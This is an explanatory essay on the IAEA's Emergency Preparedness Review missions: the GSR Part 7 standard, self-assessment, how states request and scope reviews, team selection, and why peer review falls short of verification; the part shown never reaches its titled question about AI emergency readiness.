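# IAEA peer review of national emergency preparedness, and whether the method could verify AI emergency readiness

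## What the IAEA reviews and the standard it uses

An Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) is a visit by a team of foreign experts who assess how well a country has prepared for a nuclear or radiological emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends a team only when a government asks for one. Any member state can ask, according to the IAEA's short official description, *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Service*. The experts compare the country's preparations with IAEA safety standards and give the government, or "host state", a report of their findings, but they cannot penalise anyone.

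The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Under its Statute, which took effect in July 1957, it promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and writes safety standards to protect health, life and property. Newspaper readers mostly know the agency for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A separate office, the Incident and Emergency Centre, runs EPREV, the agency's peer review of national emergency preparedness, under quite different rules.

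### What a government has to do in an emergency

A reactor accident is the hardest case. The operator has to recognise from the plant's condition that the core is in danger and warn the authorities outside at once. Those authorities may then need to evacuate the zone nearest the plant before any radioactive material has escaped. If they wait until monitors beyond the fence detect a release, the evacuees may have to travel through it. People further out may have to stay indoors or take iodine tablets, which keep the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Over the following days and weeks, the government has to keep contaminated milk and food out of the shops, treat the injured, protect its own emergency workers, deal with the waste and eventually declare the emergency over. Throughout, it has to keep the public and neighbouring states informed.

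Radiological emergencies can start from something much smaller than a reactor. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left in an abandoned building. No official knew about it for the first two weeks. The caesium inside the machine killed four people, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 others for contamination.

Most of these tasks need powers that only a state has. The IAEA cannot evacuate a district, ban the sale of milk or give orders to a fire brigade. In an emergency, it passes information between governments and arranges help for those that request it, under two treaties adopted in the months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At the end of 2024, the Early Notification Convention had 134 parties and the Assistance Convention had 129, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

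A review divides the work in the same way. Michael Scott, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who has led several EPREV missions, says in the IAEA's *Peer Review Service for Emergency Preparedness and Response Reaches 20 Year Milestone* (2019) that the mission identifies issues and the requesting state has to find solutions that fit its own circumstances.

### GSR Part 7

The IAEA reviews a country's emergency preparedness against its *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015), known as GSR Part 7 (General Safety Requirements Part 7). Thirteen international organisations sponsored it, including the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and Interpol. It replaced a 2002 edition.

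EPREV teams use 25 of the 26 numbered requirements in GSR Part 7. They leave out Requirement 3, which concerns the duties of international organisations and so does not apply to a host state. The IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Guidelines* (2018), the manual for these missions, divides the 25 into three groups.

Four of the requirements are general, and a state has to meet them before it can usefully prepare anything else. For example, under Requirement 4, on hazard assessment, the government has to establish which facilities and radioactive sources the country has, what could go wrong with each and who would be in danger. A country that skips this step cannot know how large its evacuation zones should be or which hospitals need training.

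Fourteen requirements deal with functions, meaning what people must do once an emergency begins. Under Requirement 9, the state must be able to take urgent protective actions such as evacuation and sheltering. It therefore has to decide beforehand who gives the order, which signal from the plant triggers it and which area it covers, because a committee that first meets during the emergency will probably act too late.

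The remaining seven requirements cover the infrastructure that supports those functions: legal authority, staff, coordination, plans, equipment, training and quality management. For example, Requirement 25 obliges the government to ensure that people with response duties take part in regular training, drills and exercises.

The standard contains many more obligations than its 26 headline requirements. Each requirement is followed by numbered paragraphs with further "shall" statements, which carry the same weight. In 2024 a working group of the IAEA's standards committee for emergency preparedness complained that readers may not realise this, and that explanatory paragraphs appear in the same format as those that sound binding. The group's findings are annexed to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), the plan for revising the standard. EPREV teams also use safety guides,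 which rank below the requirements. One sets out criteria for deciding when to act, another explains the preparations in more detail, and a third deals with ending an emergency.

GSR Part 7 contains some numbers, chiefly radiation doses at which protective action becomes necessary and guidance values for the exposure of emergency workers. Much of the rest relies on words like "promptly" and "adequate", which have to be interpreted for each country. In its guidelines, the IAEA accepts that there is more than one way to meet the standards, and asks reviewers to use good judgement and take the national context into account. It also acknowledges that experts' backgrounds affect how they read the text, so it makes the mission coordinator, an IAEA staff member, responsible for keeping the interpretation consistent across countries. This is a sensible arrangement, but EPREV findings still depend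 more on professional judgement than on measurement.

### The five preparedness categories

GSR Part 7 sorts hazards into five emergency preparedness categories and scales its requirements to each, so a hospital does not have to make the same preparations as a power reactor. The IAEA calls this the graded approach.

| Category | Typical hazards | Where people may need protection |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear power plants and other facilities where an accident could cause severe radiation injuries outside the site | Around the site, with some action before any release |
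| II | Some research reactors, and reactors that propel ships | Around the site, though severe injuries there are not expected |
| III | Industrial irradiation plants and some hospitals | On the site only |
| IV | Transport of radioactive material, mobile sources such as those in industrial radiography, lost or stolen sources | Anywhere, in a place that nobody can name in advance |
| V | A category I or II facility in another country whose planning zones or distances reach across the border | In the part of the state's own territory that lies within them |

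Categories I to III cover facilities at known locations, so the state can plan around them. Category IV covers emergencies that can happen wherever radioactive material travels or goes missing, and therefore applies to every state. Examples include the Goiânia accident and a lorry overturning with a radioactive source on board. The IAEA's *Building on a Decade of Emergency Preparedness Review Missions* (2014) reports that Denis Flory, then the agency's head of nuclear safety and security, told a meeting of experts that countries without nuclear power also need to be ready.

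An IAEA mission went to Latvia in autumn 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews Latvia's safety framework* reported that the country has no nuclear power plant and permanently closed its research reactor in 1998, but uses radiation sources in medicine, science and industry. Six people spent ten days on the review, according to World Nuclear News' *Latvia's nuclear emergency preparedness reviewed by IAEA*. One of their suggestions was a national mechanism to coordinate all the emergency response organisations, an administrative measure that has little to do with reactors.

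### Where the duty to be reviewed comes from

The last of the 26 requirements is that the state have a quality management programme to keep checking that its plans, equipment and training still work. The programme must include "periodic and independent appraisals", among them international ones (paragraph 6.35). Hosting an EPREV is one way to comply. The standard does not specify how many years may pass between appraisals.

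How binding the safety standards are depends on the state. The IAEA's Statute makes them binding on the agency in its own operations, and on states in operations that the agency assists. For other operations, a government is bound only if it chooses to be, usually by writing the standards into national law or regulation, as many have done in whole or in part. For a state that has not, the "shall" statements in GSR Part 7 are worded like legal requirements but amount to strong advice. Such a state can decline to host an EPREV indefinitely without breaking any rule.

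Treaties bind the states that join them, but they cover less than the IAEA standard. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which had 96 parties at the end of 2024 by the IAEA's count, requires them to have emergency plans for their nuclear power plants and to test those plans routinely. A party can meet that obligation without inviting an EPREV team. The Early Notification Convention covers what a government must tell other states after an accident that could affect them, not whether its evacuation plan would work.

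So GSR Part 7 gets most of its influence over a particular country from that country's invitation. A government that requests an EPREV agrees to let foreign experts assess its preparations against the standard, whatever its own law says about the standard. The experts can then report that an arrangement falls short of a requirement, but the government decides whether to act on that finding.

### The record since 1999

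The IAEA sent its first EPREV missions in 1999. By the IAEA's count, more than 30 states requested the service in the decade to July 2014. The agency restructured its mission reports to match the new requirements of 2015, and since 2016 a host state has had to rate its own arrangements in an online system before a team visits. In October 2018 the agency published its EPREV guidelines in its Services Series for the first time, which gave outsiders a public account of the method.

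In September 2019 the IAEA put the total at 48 missions in 43 countries. Missions have continued since then, Latvia's among them, so the number is higher now. But the 2019 figure repays a little arithmetic. The agency listed 170 member states in its 2018 guidelines, which means that about a quarter had hosted a mission in the service's first twenty years. And 48 missions in 43 countries leave room for at most five repeat visits. Whatever "periodic" means in paragraph 6.35, very few states had by then used EPREV to meet it. (They may have used other appraisals. The IAEA's much older service for operational safety at nuclear power plants, which also looks at emergency preparations on the site, had 227 missions behind it by the end of 2024.)

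Interest may have grown since the early years, particularly among countries with reactors. Juan Carlos Lentijo, who had succeeded Flory as the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said in 2019 that it had, and cited Canada, which had hosted a mission that June. This is weak evidence of a trend, because he gave only one example and the IAEA runs the service.

The IAEA's June 2025 plan for revising the standard would drop the division into general, functional and infrastructure requirements, because the working group found that it made the document hard to navigate. The new text would instead follow the course of events, from preparedness through response to the transition back to ordinary life. The planners also concluded that the 2015 edition is written too much from the standpoint of a nuclear regulator, and they want to address civil protection services and disaster agencies directly. They do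 not expect to change the numerical dose values.

Under the provisional schedule, member states will comment on a draft in early 2028 and the IAEA will publish the new edition in the second quarter of 2030. That would be fifteen years after the current edition, which came thirteen years after the one before it. The 2018 EPREV guidelines follow the 2015 text requirement by requirement and include a matrix that matches each requirement with the organisations responsible for it, so changing the standard's structure would presumably require new guidelines.

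### Peer review and verification, arrangements and capability

An EPREV is a peer review in which experts from other states assess a state's emergency preparedness and give advice, with no penalty afterward. Verification means checking a state's claim with evidence that the state does not control, well enough that other states can rely on the result. Safeguards inspectors come much closer to verification than an EPREV does, because they take their own measurements of nuclear material.

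The IAEA describes an EPREV as "credible, independent, objective", which makes it easy to confuse independent reviewers with independent evidence. The experts may well fit that description, since they come from abroad and have no stake in flattering the ministry that receives them. But the host state supplies the plans, laws and exercise reports that the team reads, and its officials answer the team's questions. An honest and competent expert who works from material that the host chose can still reach a wrong conclusion, and a second government that reads the report has no separate means of finding out.

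The planned revision of GSR Part 7 may add to the confusion, because its draft table of contents has a heading "Verification" under emergency preparedness. The plan describes governments assigning responsibilities within their own emergency systems and verifying that the organisations concerned fulfil them. This self-checking is useful, but it does not help a neighbouring state that doubts the results.

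The other two terms are arrangements, meaning the plans, roles, equipment and agreements that exist, and capability, meaning the demonstrated ability to carry them out. Suppose a district near a reactor has a signed contract with a bus company, a list of pick-up points and a named official who can order an evacuation. Those are arrangements, and a visitor can confirm them in an afternoon. Documents can't show whether forty drivers would turn up on a winter night and drive towards the plant, which is a question of capability.

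The IAEA's glossary defines emergency arrangements as the elements necessary to provide a capability. A district without buses, for example, cannot evacuate anyone by bus. But a response can still fail when all the necessary elements are present. The first stated objective of an EPREV is to assess the host state's "capability to respond", yet most of the 25 requirements concern whether something exists or whether somebody has been given a job.

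The most direct evidence of capability comes from a real emergency or a demanding exercise. An EPREV does not examine the response to actual emergencies, although the host provides reports on past ones. Reviewers may watch an exercise during a mission, which gives them better evidence of capability than any plan can. The review is still not verification, because the host may have chosen the scenario, the date and the people on duty. An inspector can also verify an arrangement without establishing capability, for example by arriving unannounced and counting the buses without learning whether anyone would drive them.

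## Deciding to invite a mission and making the request

A government that hosts an EPREV opens its emergency plans to foreign reviewers, ties up officials from many organisations for 6 to 12 days and receives a written account of its shortcomings. It gets no licence or legal standing in return, so someone inside the government has to want the review enough to argue for it.

### Why governments invite a review

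The most obvious reason to invite a mission is a first nuclear power plant, because the country has no experience of running one to plan from. The United Arab Emirates hosted an EPREV while it was building its plant at Barakah, and asked for a follow-up in 2019 as the first reactor neared completion. Christer Viktorsson, then head of the country's nuclear regulator, told the IAEA that the missions had been "instrumental" in building up its emergency system.

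Belarus was in a similar position. It hosted a mission in 2010, before construction of its plant began, and the IAEA records another in 2018, two years before the plant first supplied electricity. Belarus may also have wanted to reassure Lithuania, whose capital, Vilnius, is about 50 kilometres from the site and whose government campaigned against the plant as unsafe. If so, the missions failed in that purpose, because Lithuania went on objecting.

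A review can also help officials at home. A radiation safety authority depends on ministries, hospitals and fire services that it cannot command and that have other priorities. The IAEA lists raising the profile of emergency preparedness and involving senior officials among the benefits of hosting. Finland hosted a mission in 2026, and according to World Nuclear News' *Finland's readiness for nuclear emergencies assessed by IAEA*, the experts wanted more systematic coordination at national level. Karim Peltonen, a director at STUK, the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority that hosted the visit, singled out coordination as the area where their advice would help. STUK can now present that advice to the rest of the government as the view of outsiders with no stake in Finnish budgets.

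Peltonen also said that the mission demonstrated Finland's commitment to "the rule-based world order". Energy Jobline (2025) reported that Latvia's climate and energy minister, Kaspars Melnis, gave more domestic reasons, which were to compare the country's systems with international practice and to ensure public confidence. Officials tend to make such remarks when a mission ends, so the remarks are weak evidence of why the government invited one.

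A history of inviting reviewers also helps when something goes wrong. After an incident at Barakah on 17 May 2026, the UAE government asked the IAEA for an advisory mission, not an EPREV, to review how the operator and the regulator had responded. Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE's emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026) reports that Karine Herviou, the IAEA's current head of nuclear safety and security, praised the operator's handling of the incident and recalled the many reviews the country had requested over the years.

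### Which nuclear states have hosted one

The IAEA's *Assessment of National EPR Capabilities* (2013), a set of training slides, lists the 32 missions from 1999 to 2012, which went to 29 countries. Only four of those countries were running nuclear power plants when the reviewers came: Armenia, Pakistan, Romania and Russia. Russia's invitations covered just two northern regions, Murmansk and Arkhangelsk, where it bases or builds nuclear-powered ships. The United States, France, Japan, China, India and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

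More countries with power reactors have since invited missions. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists a mission to South Africa in February 2014. Hungary followed in 2016, Slovenia in 2017, Canada in 2019 and Finland in 2026. Canada appears to be the largest nuclear country to have invited a review of its national arrangements.

This partly supports the IAEA's 2019 statement that interest was growing among countries with nuclear plants. But the total number of missions seems to have fallen. The training slides show eight in 2012. The IAEA counted two in 2016, to Hungary and Indonesia, and there were two in 2018, to Belarus and Cuba. At two a year, the agency would need about 90 years to visit each of its roughly 180 current members once.

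The absent governments accept other kinds of IAEA review. The United States hosted a follow-up review of its nuclear regulator in 2014. The IAEA's calendar lists twelve missions between December 2024 and June 2025. Three of them examined plants in China, France and Russia, but none of the twelve was an EPREV. Some of these governments also lend their experts. According to the IAEA, the nine-person team that went to Hungary had a French member, and Michael Scott of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has led several missions.

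Part of the explanation may be that an EPREV needs the agreement of more organisations. A nuclear regulator can more or less volunteer itself for the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), the IAEA's peer review of regulators, and a power company can prepare its own plant for an operational safety review. An EPREV also involves the police, hospitals, local councils and the civil protection service, and in a federal country some of these answer to a different level of government. States with large nuclear programmes also have long-established exercises and may expect to learn little from visitors, or they may fear an embarrassing report. Governments rarely have to explain why they did not invite a mission, so outsiders can only guess.

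According to the training slides, one of the ten modules in an IRRS mission covers the regulator's role in emergency preparedness, including how the regulator checks that plant operators meet their obligations. The mission would not establish, for example, whether the ambulance service knows how to handle a contaminated patient.

### The letter from the Permanent Mission

A government that has made up its mind writes to the IAEA through its Permanent Mission, the diplomatic office that represents it at the agency. Under the IAEA's guidelines, the letter contains:

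- the period in which the state would like the mission to come
- the proposed scope, which can be the whole national system or only certain preparedness categories
- how the state proposes to fund the mission
- the name of a senior official who will coordinate it on the host's side
- every organisation that would take part

The last item, agreement to cooperate, can take the most work. Reviewers will want to interview staff at the health ministry and regional governments, so the coordinator needs to find out before the letter goes out whether any of them has not agreed.

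If scheduling and money allow, the head of the IAEA's safety department normally replies with a formal letter and appoints an IAEA staff member to coordinate the mission from Vienna. The two coordinators then start working out the details that will go into the terms of reference. They need to start early because they hold the preparatory meeting at least six months before the reviewers arrive. For comparison, the Russian nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, was discussing preparations for its own IRRS review with the IAEA in September 2025, thirteen months ahead (Rostekhnadzor, 2025).

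The scope and dates that a government proposes in its request letter affect what the review can find. A government that expects reviewers to find weaknesses in its arrangements for a reactor accident can ask for a mission on lost radioactive sources instead. If it plans to reorganise its emergency services next spring, it can ask for the mission to take place the following autumn. Either choice can have an innocent reason, and a reader of the report will seldom be able to tell whether it did.

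### The self-assessment and its six levels

Before the IAEA agrees to a mission, the state has to rate its own preparedness in the Emergency Preparedness and Response Information Management System (EPRIMS), which the agency runs online. All the organisations involved are supposed to contribute, and the state cites the laws and plans that support its answers. Normally the state has to cover every preparedness category that applies to it, even if it wants reviewers to look at only one. The IAEA coordinator therefore has information on more categories than the mission may review, although all of it comes from the host.

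For the requirements in GSR Part 7, the state chooses among six levels:

| How far the state meets the requirement | Is there a plan to close the gap? |
|---|---|
| Fully met | Not needed |
| Almost fully met | Not specified |
| Partially met, and the gap is "not so significant" | Yes |
| Partially met, and the gap is "somewhat significant" | Yes |
| Partially met, and the gap is very significant | Not specified |
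| No arrangement in place | No initiative to meet the requirement |

The scale combines the size of a gap with whether anyone intends to close it. Suppose a country has trained half of the hospital staff it needs and has no plan to train the rest. If officials consider the gap "somewhat significant", no level fits, because that rating assumes an action plan. They can write a plan, overstate the gap as very significant, or understate it by rating the requirement as almost fully met. The designers presumably hoped that officials would write a plan, which would be useful. But the rating can then improve before any more staff are trained.

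The guidelines also give no thresholds for "somewhat" or "very", so two countries with the same shortage of trained nurses could rate themselves differently. This makes the ratings a poor basis for comparing states. They are more useful within one country, because the regulator, the health ministry and the civil protection service have to discuss each gap together to agree on a rating.

The IAEA coordinator uses the ratings to decide which subjects need close attention and what expertise the team should have. The reviewers also receive the self-assessment. They judge the underlying arrangements against the standard, but under the guidelines they do not evaluate the individual ratings during the mission. A "fully met" rating in EPRIMS therefore remains the government's own opinion, even after an EPREV. The state also chooses a confidentiality setting when it submits the assessment.

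How honestly governments rate themselves probably depends on what they want. A government that hopes for equipment and training has a reason to admit its weaknesses, or even to exaggerate them. One that wants good publicity before it loads fuel into a new reactor has a reason to understate them, though six foreign experts may notice that it has done so.

### Acceptance, postponement and the states nobody reviews

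Once the IAEA has enough information, it accepts the request or postpones the mission. It postpones if the coordinator concludes, after consulting the host, that the country would benefit more from help building basic capacity than from a review. The agency's technical cooperation department then usually arranges that help. The guidelines set no minimum score for receiving a mission, so the decision is a matter of judgement.

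The policy is reasonable because a country with no national emergency plan does not need eight people to visit for ten days to confirm that it lacks one. The money would be better spent on helping the country write a plan.

It does, however, affect what anyone can conclude from the missions that go ahead. Unwilling governments never apply, some of the least prepared apply and have to wait, and several of the states with the most reactors have apparently not asked. The countries that receive missions are not a representative sample of IAEA members, so the average EPREV report does not show how ready the world is for a nuclear emergency.

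It is harder to establish the direction of the bias than to show that it exists. The IAEA can postpone missions to the least prepared countries, which could make the hosts better prepared than other countries. But the self-assessment only became compulsory in 2016, and earlier hosts included Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries with few resources for this kind of work. Those missions may well have found worse arrangements than reviewers would have found in France or Japan. Any comparison of findings before and after 2016 has to allow for the change in how countries came to host missions.

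A neighbouring country cannot easily tell why a government has not had an EPREV. The government might have something to hide, be waiting for training or think its own exercises are sufficient. The IAEA's public calendar does not help distinguish between these reasons because it lists missions but not requests or postponements.

### The attempt to change this after Fukushima

Reviews are voluntary mainly because governments have never given the IAEA the authority to impose them. Each state is responsible for nuclear safety on its own territory, a principle that also underlies the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and emergency planning involves police powers and military help that governments guard closely. Compulsory reviews might also reveal less. Reviewers depend on officials to hand over documents and speak frankly about what does not work, and officials who never wanted the visit could meet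 their formal obligations while saying very little.

But this argument applies only to governments willing to be reviewed. In 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, tried to reach the others. That March, an earthquake and tsunami had cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors had melted down. Opening a ministerial conference in Vienna on 20 June, Amano proposed, among other measures, that the IAEA review the safety of randomly chosen reactors, covering about one plant in ten over three years. He argued that operators would have an extra incentive to maintain high standards if they knew that any plant could be chosen.

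With about 440 reactors operating worldwide, reviewing one in ten would have meant about 44 reviews in each three-year round. The scheme was still mild, since any given reactor would have had a nine in ten chance of not being reviewed in a round, the reviewers could not have punished anyone, and governments would have had to agree to it first. It also did not cover national emergency preparedness. But it would have stopped hosts from choosing which plant to offer and when, and no amount of expertise on the review team can make up for hosts having that choice.

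Governments did not accept random selection, and the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety left it out. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the plan on 13 September 2011, and the General Conference endorsed it nine days later. According to press accounts of the negotiations, the United States, India and China were among the governments that wanted safety to remain a national responsibility. Germany and Switzerland were among those that considered the result too weak.

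The plan still put some pressure on states to invite reviewers. Each country with nuclear power plants was to "voluntarily host" at least one operational safety review within three years, and to host reviews of its regulator regularly. The wording on emergency preparedness was looser. States were to review their own arrangements promptly and then at regular intervals, with EPREV missions available "as requested" and no deadline for inviting one.

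### The European Union's duty to invite

European Union members had already accepted the kind of obligation that the IAEA's wider membership would not. The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive, strengthened in 2014, requires each member state to assess its national framework and regulator at least once every ten years and to invite an international peer review of "relevant segments" of them. Each state must report the outcome to the other members and the European Commission, which can take a government to court for ignoring a directive.

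The directive lets the state choose which segments to have reviewed. It covers the safety of nuclear installations and the bodies that supervise them, so an IRRS mission is the natural way to comply. Most of the rules on protecting the public off-site are in a separate 2013 directive on radiation protection, which does not require states to invite foreign reviewers. A member state could therefore meet its obligations for decades without hosting an EPREV.

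The 2014 amendments added two kinds of review. At least every six years, the member states examine one technical subject together. They examined the ageing of reactors first, in 2017, and later fire protection. If an accident is serious enough to require protective measures outside the site, the country concerned must also invite an international peer review without undue delay, though this review comes too late to improve the response.

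Hungary, Slovenia, Latvia and Finland seem to have gone further than EU law required when they invited EPREV missions. Slovenia also invited the reviewers back for a five-day follow-up, which the European Nuclear Society's *IAEA Concluded A Successful EPREV Mission in Slovenia* describes. The EU's experience suggests that sovereign states will accept a duty to be reviewed at fixed intervals. But EU members accepted it within a union that already had common nuclear law and a court, and they kept control over what the reviewers would look at.

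### Reviewers from rival states

Governments can accept experts even from countries they regard as adversaries, as China did for a 12-day IRRS review of its nuclear regulation that ended on 11 July 2025. The IAEA (2025) lists 20 senior regulators from 17 countries on the team, including the United States and Russia, along with four IAEA staff and an observer from Japan. Mark Foy, formerly the United Kingdom's chief nuclear inspector, led the team, which visited seven facilities, including a power plant, a fuel cycle facility and a hospital.

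The team was complimentary but recommended that China clarify its strategies for protecting people in a nuclear or radiological emergency. The recommendation mattered because China was operating 59 reactors and building 32 more at the time. The IAEA said the government planned to publish the full report.

Russia's case is less clear. It hosted regulatory reviews in 2009 and 2013 (IAEA, 2013), then waited thirteen years for the next, longer than EU members are allowed to wait. That mission ran from late October to 6 November 2026. RusCable.ru's *Александр Новак принял участие в совещании миссии МАГАТЭ* (2026), a Russian trade press report on the opening meeting, describes a team of 26 experts led by Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan and names 17 countries they came from. These include Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, which have all imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, but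 not the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany.

Russia may not have wanted experts from those four countries, or the countries may have declined to send any. An earlier mission drew on an even narrower range of countries. When the IAEA reviewed operational safety at Russia's Novovoronezh plant in January 2025, the outside experts came from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, according to the IAEA (2025). Even if they were all excellent engineers, a sceptical government in Warsaw or Kyiv would probably still trust the report more if one of its own experts had taken part.

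The result was useful to Russian officials in any case. Herviou told the closing press conference by video link that Russia complied with IAEA safety standards at a "fairly high" level ("достаточно высоком"). The headline of *МАГАТЭ* (2026), a report by the state-owned business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), was that Russia ensured the safety of its nuclear facilities "at a high level". This omitted "fairly" and replaced a judgement about the regulatory system with one about the safety of the facilities themselves.

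A state's willingness to admit a rival's experts also depends on what they would see. In October 2026 the IAEA was preparing to send staff to 19 electricity substations that supply Ukraine's nuclear plants, which Russia had repeatedly attacked. Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of the Ukrainian nuclear regulator, opposed the idea in LB.ua's *Місія МАГАТЕ на стратегічних підстанціях Україні. Хто побачить таємниці нашої енергетики* (2026). He feared that Russians at the agency would see details of air defences and repairs, and that these would reach the Russian military. In mid-2025 the IAEA's secretariat employed 44 Russians and 12 Ukrainians. Plachkov also claimed that missiles had struck substations a few hours after earlier IAEA visits. That would not show that the visits caused the strikes, because Russia was attacking the grid so often.

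Although those visits were wartime monitoring rather than peer review, the files for an EPREV can contain similar material, such as the location of a command centre, its backup power supply and the routes for emergency vehicles. The Chinese regulator could show American experts how it plans inspections without revealing much of military value, but this is harder for a national emergency system. The IAEA's guidelines allow a host to mark documents as restricted and to agree with the agency on who may read them.

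## Setting the limits of the review

After the IAEA accepts a request, it and the host state must agree on the mission's terms of reference, which set the scope, team, schedule and rules. They do this at a two-day preparatory meeting, normally held in the host country. The host can probably influence the findings more at this meeting than during the mission.

The IAEA sends draft terms for the review at least a month before the meeting and the final text within a month after it. At the meeting, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator meet the host's coordinator and senior people from the main organisations under review. In the IAEA's sample agenda, the host spends most of the first day presenting its emergency system and its self-assessment, which leaves one hour for the dates, the scope, the likely reviewers and the main sites. On the second day the two sides go through the draft terms,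 including visas, hotels and press conferences.

### What the host can negotiate

The most important choice is which hazards to include. According to the IAEA, a mission can cover anything from one installation to all of a country's arrangements. A narrow scope allows more depth, since a small team with ten days can examine reactor accidents properly but could cover every hazard only thinly. Canada, for example, limited its 2019 mission to emergencies at nuclear power plants. However, the report will contain nothing about the hazards left out, and a reader who knows only that the country "hosted an EPREV" may assume that the mission covered them.

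The IAEA sets one limit on how far a host can narrow the scope. The review has to include every level, from local to national, for the hazards that remain. A government can leave out lost radioactive sources, but if it includes reactor accidents, it can't leave out the district council that would have to organise the evacuation buses.

The agency is stricter about limits on scope when it reviews regulators. According to the IAEA's *IRRS home* page, a state that wants to exclude an agency or a type of facility from a regulatory review should justify the exclusion, and the IAEA then classes the mission as limited in scope. The terms of reference for an EPREV also state whether the scope is full or limited, but the guidelines do not call for the host to give a reason.

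The host and the IAEA also agree on which sites the team will visit, such as an emergency operations centre, a training school or a nuclear plant. The IAEA wants few visits, chosen with the self-assessment in mind, because travel takes time that reviewers need for interviews. The host is supposed to arrange security clearances for these facilities at least six weeks ahead. That is reasonable at a nuclear plant, but it means staff know who is coming and when. If a government proposes two of its country's 30 district emergency centres, the reviewers will learn a good deal about those two and very little about the other 28. Two centres picked at random would be better evidence about the rest.

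The documents are due two months before the mission, and each reviewer must send the coordinator a note of first impressions two weeks before it. That leaves the team about six weeks to read laws, hazard assessments and emergency plans. Few governments could afford to translate all of this into English. Under the sample terms, the government provides the laws, the hazard assessment and the national plan in English, but only the table of contents and selected sections of each facility's emergency plan. For detailed procedures, it need only provide a list in English. Reviewers can ask for more once they arrive. If nobody on the team can read a document, an official explains its contents aloud, and the reviewer has to rely on that summary.

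The IAEA's two lists of documents also differ. In the body of the guidelines, the agency asks for evaluation reports from exercises and after-action reports from real emergencies. The minimum list in the sample terms of reference omits both and, on exercises, includes only the "exercise and training programmes". This may be an oversight, but a host that copies the sample can leave out the best written evidence of its capability. For example, if half of a district's sirens failed in a test, the evaluation report would record the failure, while the exercise programme would show only that a test was planned.

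A host that marks documents as confidential protects its security but makes the findings harder to check. Reviewers have to record the basis for every recommendation in their report, but a reader who cannot see a restricted document has to trust the reviewers' account of it.

Observers can join the team if the host's coordinator agrees. The IAEA uses observer places partly to train future reviewers, and a neighbouring government could use one to hear how frankly officials answer. But the host can refuse observers, and the neighbour with the most doubts is the easiest to refuse.

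The media plan has a similar trade-off. Officials will speak more openly about their failures if they don't expect the press to report them. Reviewers may therefore tell journalists that the mission is taking place, but must refer all other questions to the official spokespersons, even after the reviewers have gone home. But a reviewer who thinks the published findings are too kind has no agreed way to say so. The host's influence over the press release is less clear. Under the guidelines, the IAEA alone writes it after the host has commented, but the sample terms call for a joint release.

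Finally, the two sides decide whether the team will watch an emergency exercise. The IAEA discourages this unless they include it in the scope at the preparatory meeting, because an exercise is a lot of work for a host already busy with the mission, and watching one properly may take more than one reviewer for much of a day.

The second reason seems weak. The sample schedule gives a team of six reviewers about five days for visits and interviews, or about thirty working days in total. Sending two reviewers to an exercise for a day would use about 7 per cent of that time and provide the only direct evidence of capability that the mission is likely to get. The host could reduce its burden by timing the mission to coincide with an exercise it already planned to hold. An older IAEA fact sheet, *Peer Review Service*, describes a basic five-day mission that the host and the agency could extend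 so that the team could observe and evaluate an exercise.

### How the IAEA chooses the team

The IAEA coordinator recruits the reviewers in consultation with the host. They normally settle the list three to four months before the mission to leave time for visas and clearances. A standard team has one leader, one IAEA coordinator and up to six reviewers, although the agency can add deputies when, for example, the plants are far from the capital. Teams can also exceed these numbers. World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses emergency preparedness in Canada* reported that the team sent to Canada had 11 members.

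The leader must have at least seven years' experience of emergency preparedness in the areas under review, several earlier peer reviews and a good reputation among colleagues. Reviewers need an excellent knowledge of the IAEA standards, practical experience of the kind of facility involved and the ability to write reports in English. They must also have completed the IAEA's home-based training within the previous 12 months. The IAEA then has some rules for the team as a whole:

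- At least one member speaks the host's language.
- At least one has served on an EPREV before, and at least one has not.
- One comes from the host's region, and the others should represent a range of regions.
- Some have experience of managing complex emergencies that did not involve radiation.

Consultation could let a host pick friendly reviewers, but the rules make it hard to pick incompetent ones. The host also doesn't draw up the list, and the IAEA coordinator serves on the team.

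The IAEA's criteria for EPREV teams include no test of independence and do not mention conflicts of interest. For reviews of regulators, the IAEA says it consults the host to avoid such conflicts. The host also issues the visas and security clearances, so in practice it can block a team member without formally objecting.

The regional rules do not solve the problem either. Belarus could satisfy the requirement for a reviewer from its own region by having a Lithuanian, whose government opposed the Belarusian plant, or a Russian, whose country built it. Experts from five countries, including Belarus and Iran, reviewed Russia's Novovoronezh plant in 2025 under a different IAEA service. An EPREV team from the same five countries would represent "various regions".

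A host could end up with a team of experts drawn entirely from friendly governments without breaking any rule. But the IAEA's need for experts limits how selective anyone can be. The agency describes recruiting for its regulatory reviews, which typically need 12 to 21 people each, as a continuous challenge. A government that wanted a flattering report would probably gain more by narrowing the scope, because even a hostile expert cannot criticise arrangements that the terms of reference exclude.

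The choice of leader matters most, since the leader has the final say on the mission's findings. Chris Dijkens, a former Dutch official, spoke for the first team sent to Hungary and told the IAEA that the country's self-assessment was "thorough and objective". He then led the follow-up mission, according to the IAEA (2022). The Budapest Business Journal's *IAEA reviews Hungary's nuclear emergency preparedness, response framework* reported that his seven-person team included experts from Canada, France, Germany and Portugal. The IAEA prefers to send the same people back where it can. They already know the country, but they may find it harder to notice something they missed the first time.

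### What an EPREV leaves out

The host negotiates within limits that the IAEA has already set. To avoid duplicating its other services, the IAEA excludes several subjects from every EPREV:

- the details of the country's legal and regulatory system for emergencies
- arrangements inside nuclear power plants, except where they connect with the authorities outside
- the response to security events such as theft or sabotage, unless the event causes a nuclear or radiological emergency
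- the response to emergencies that have actually happened

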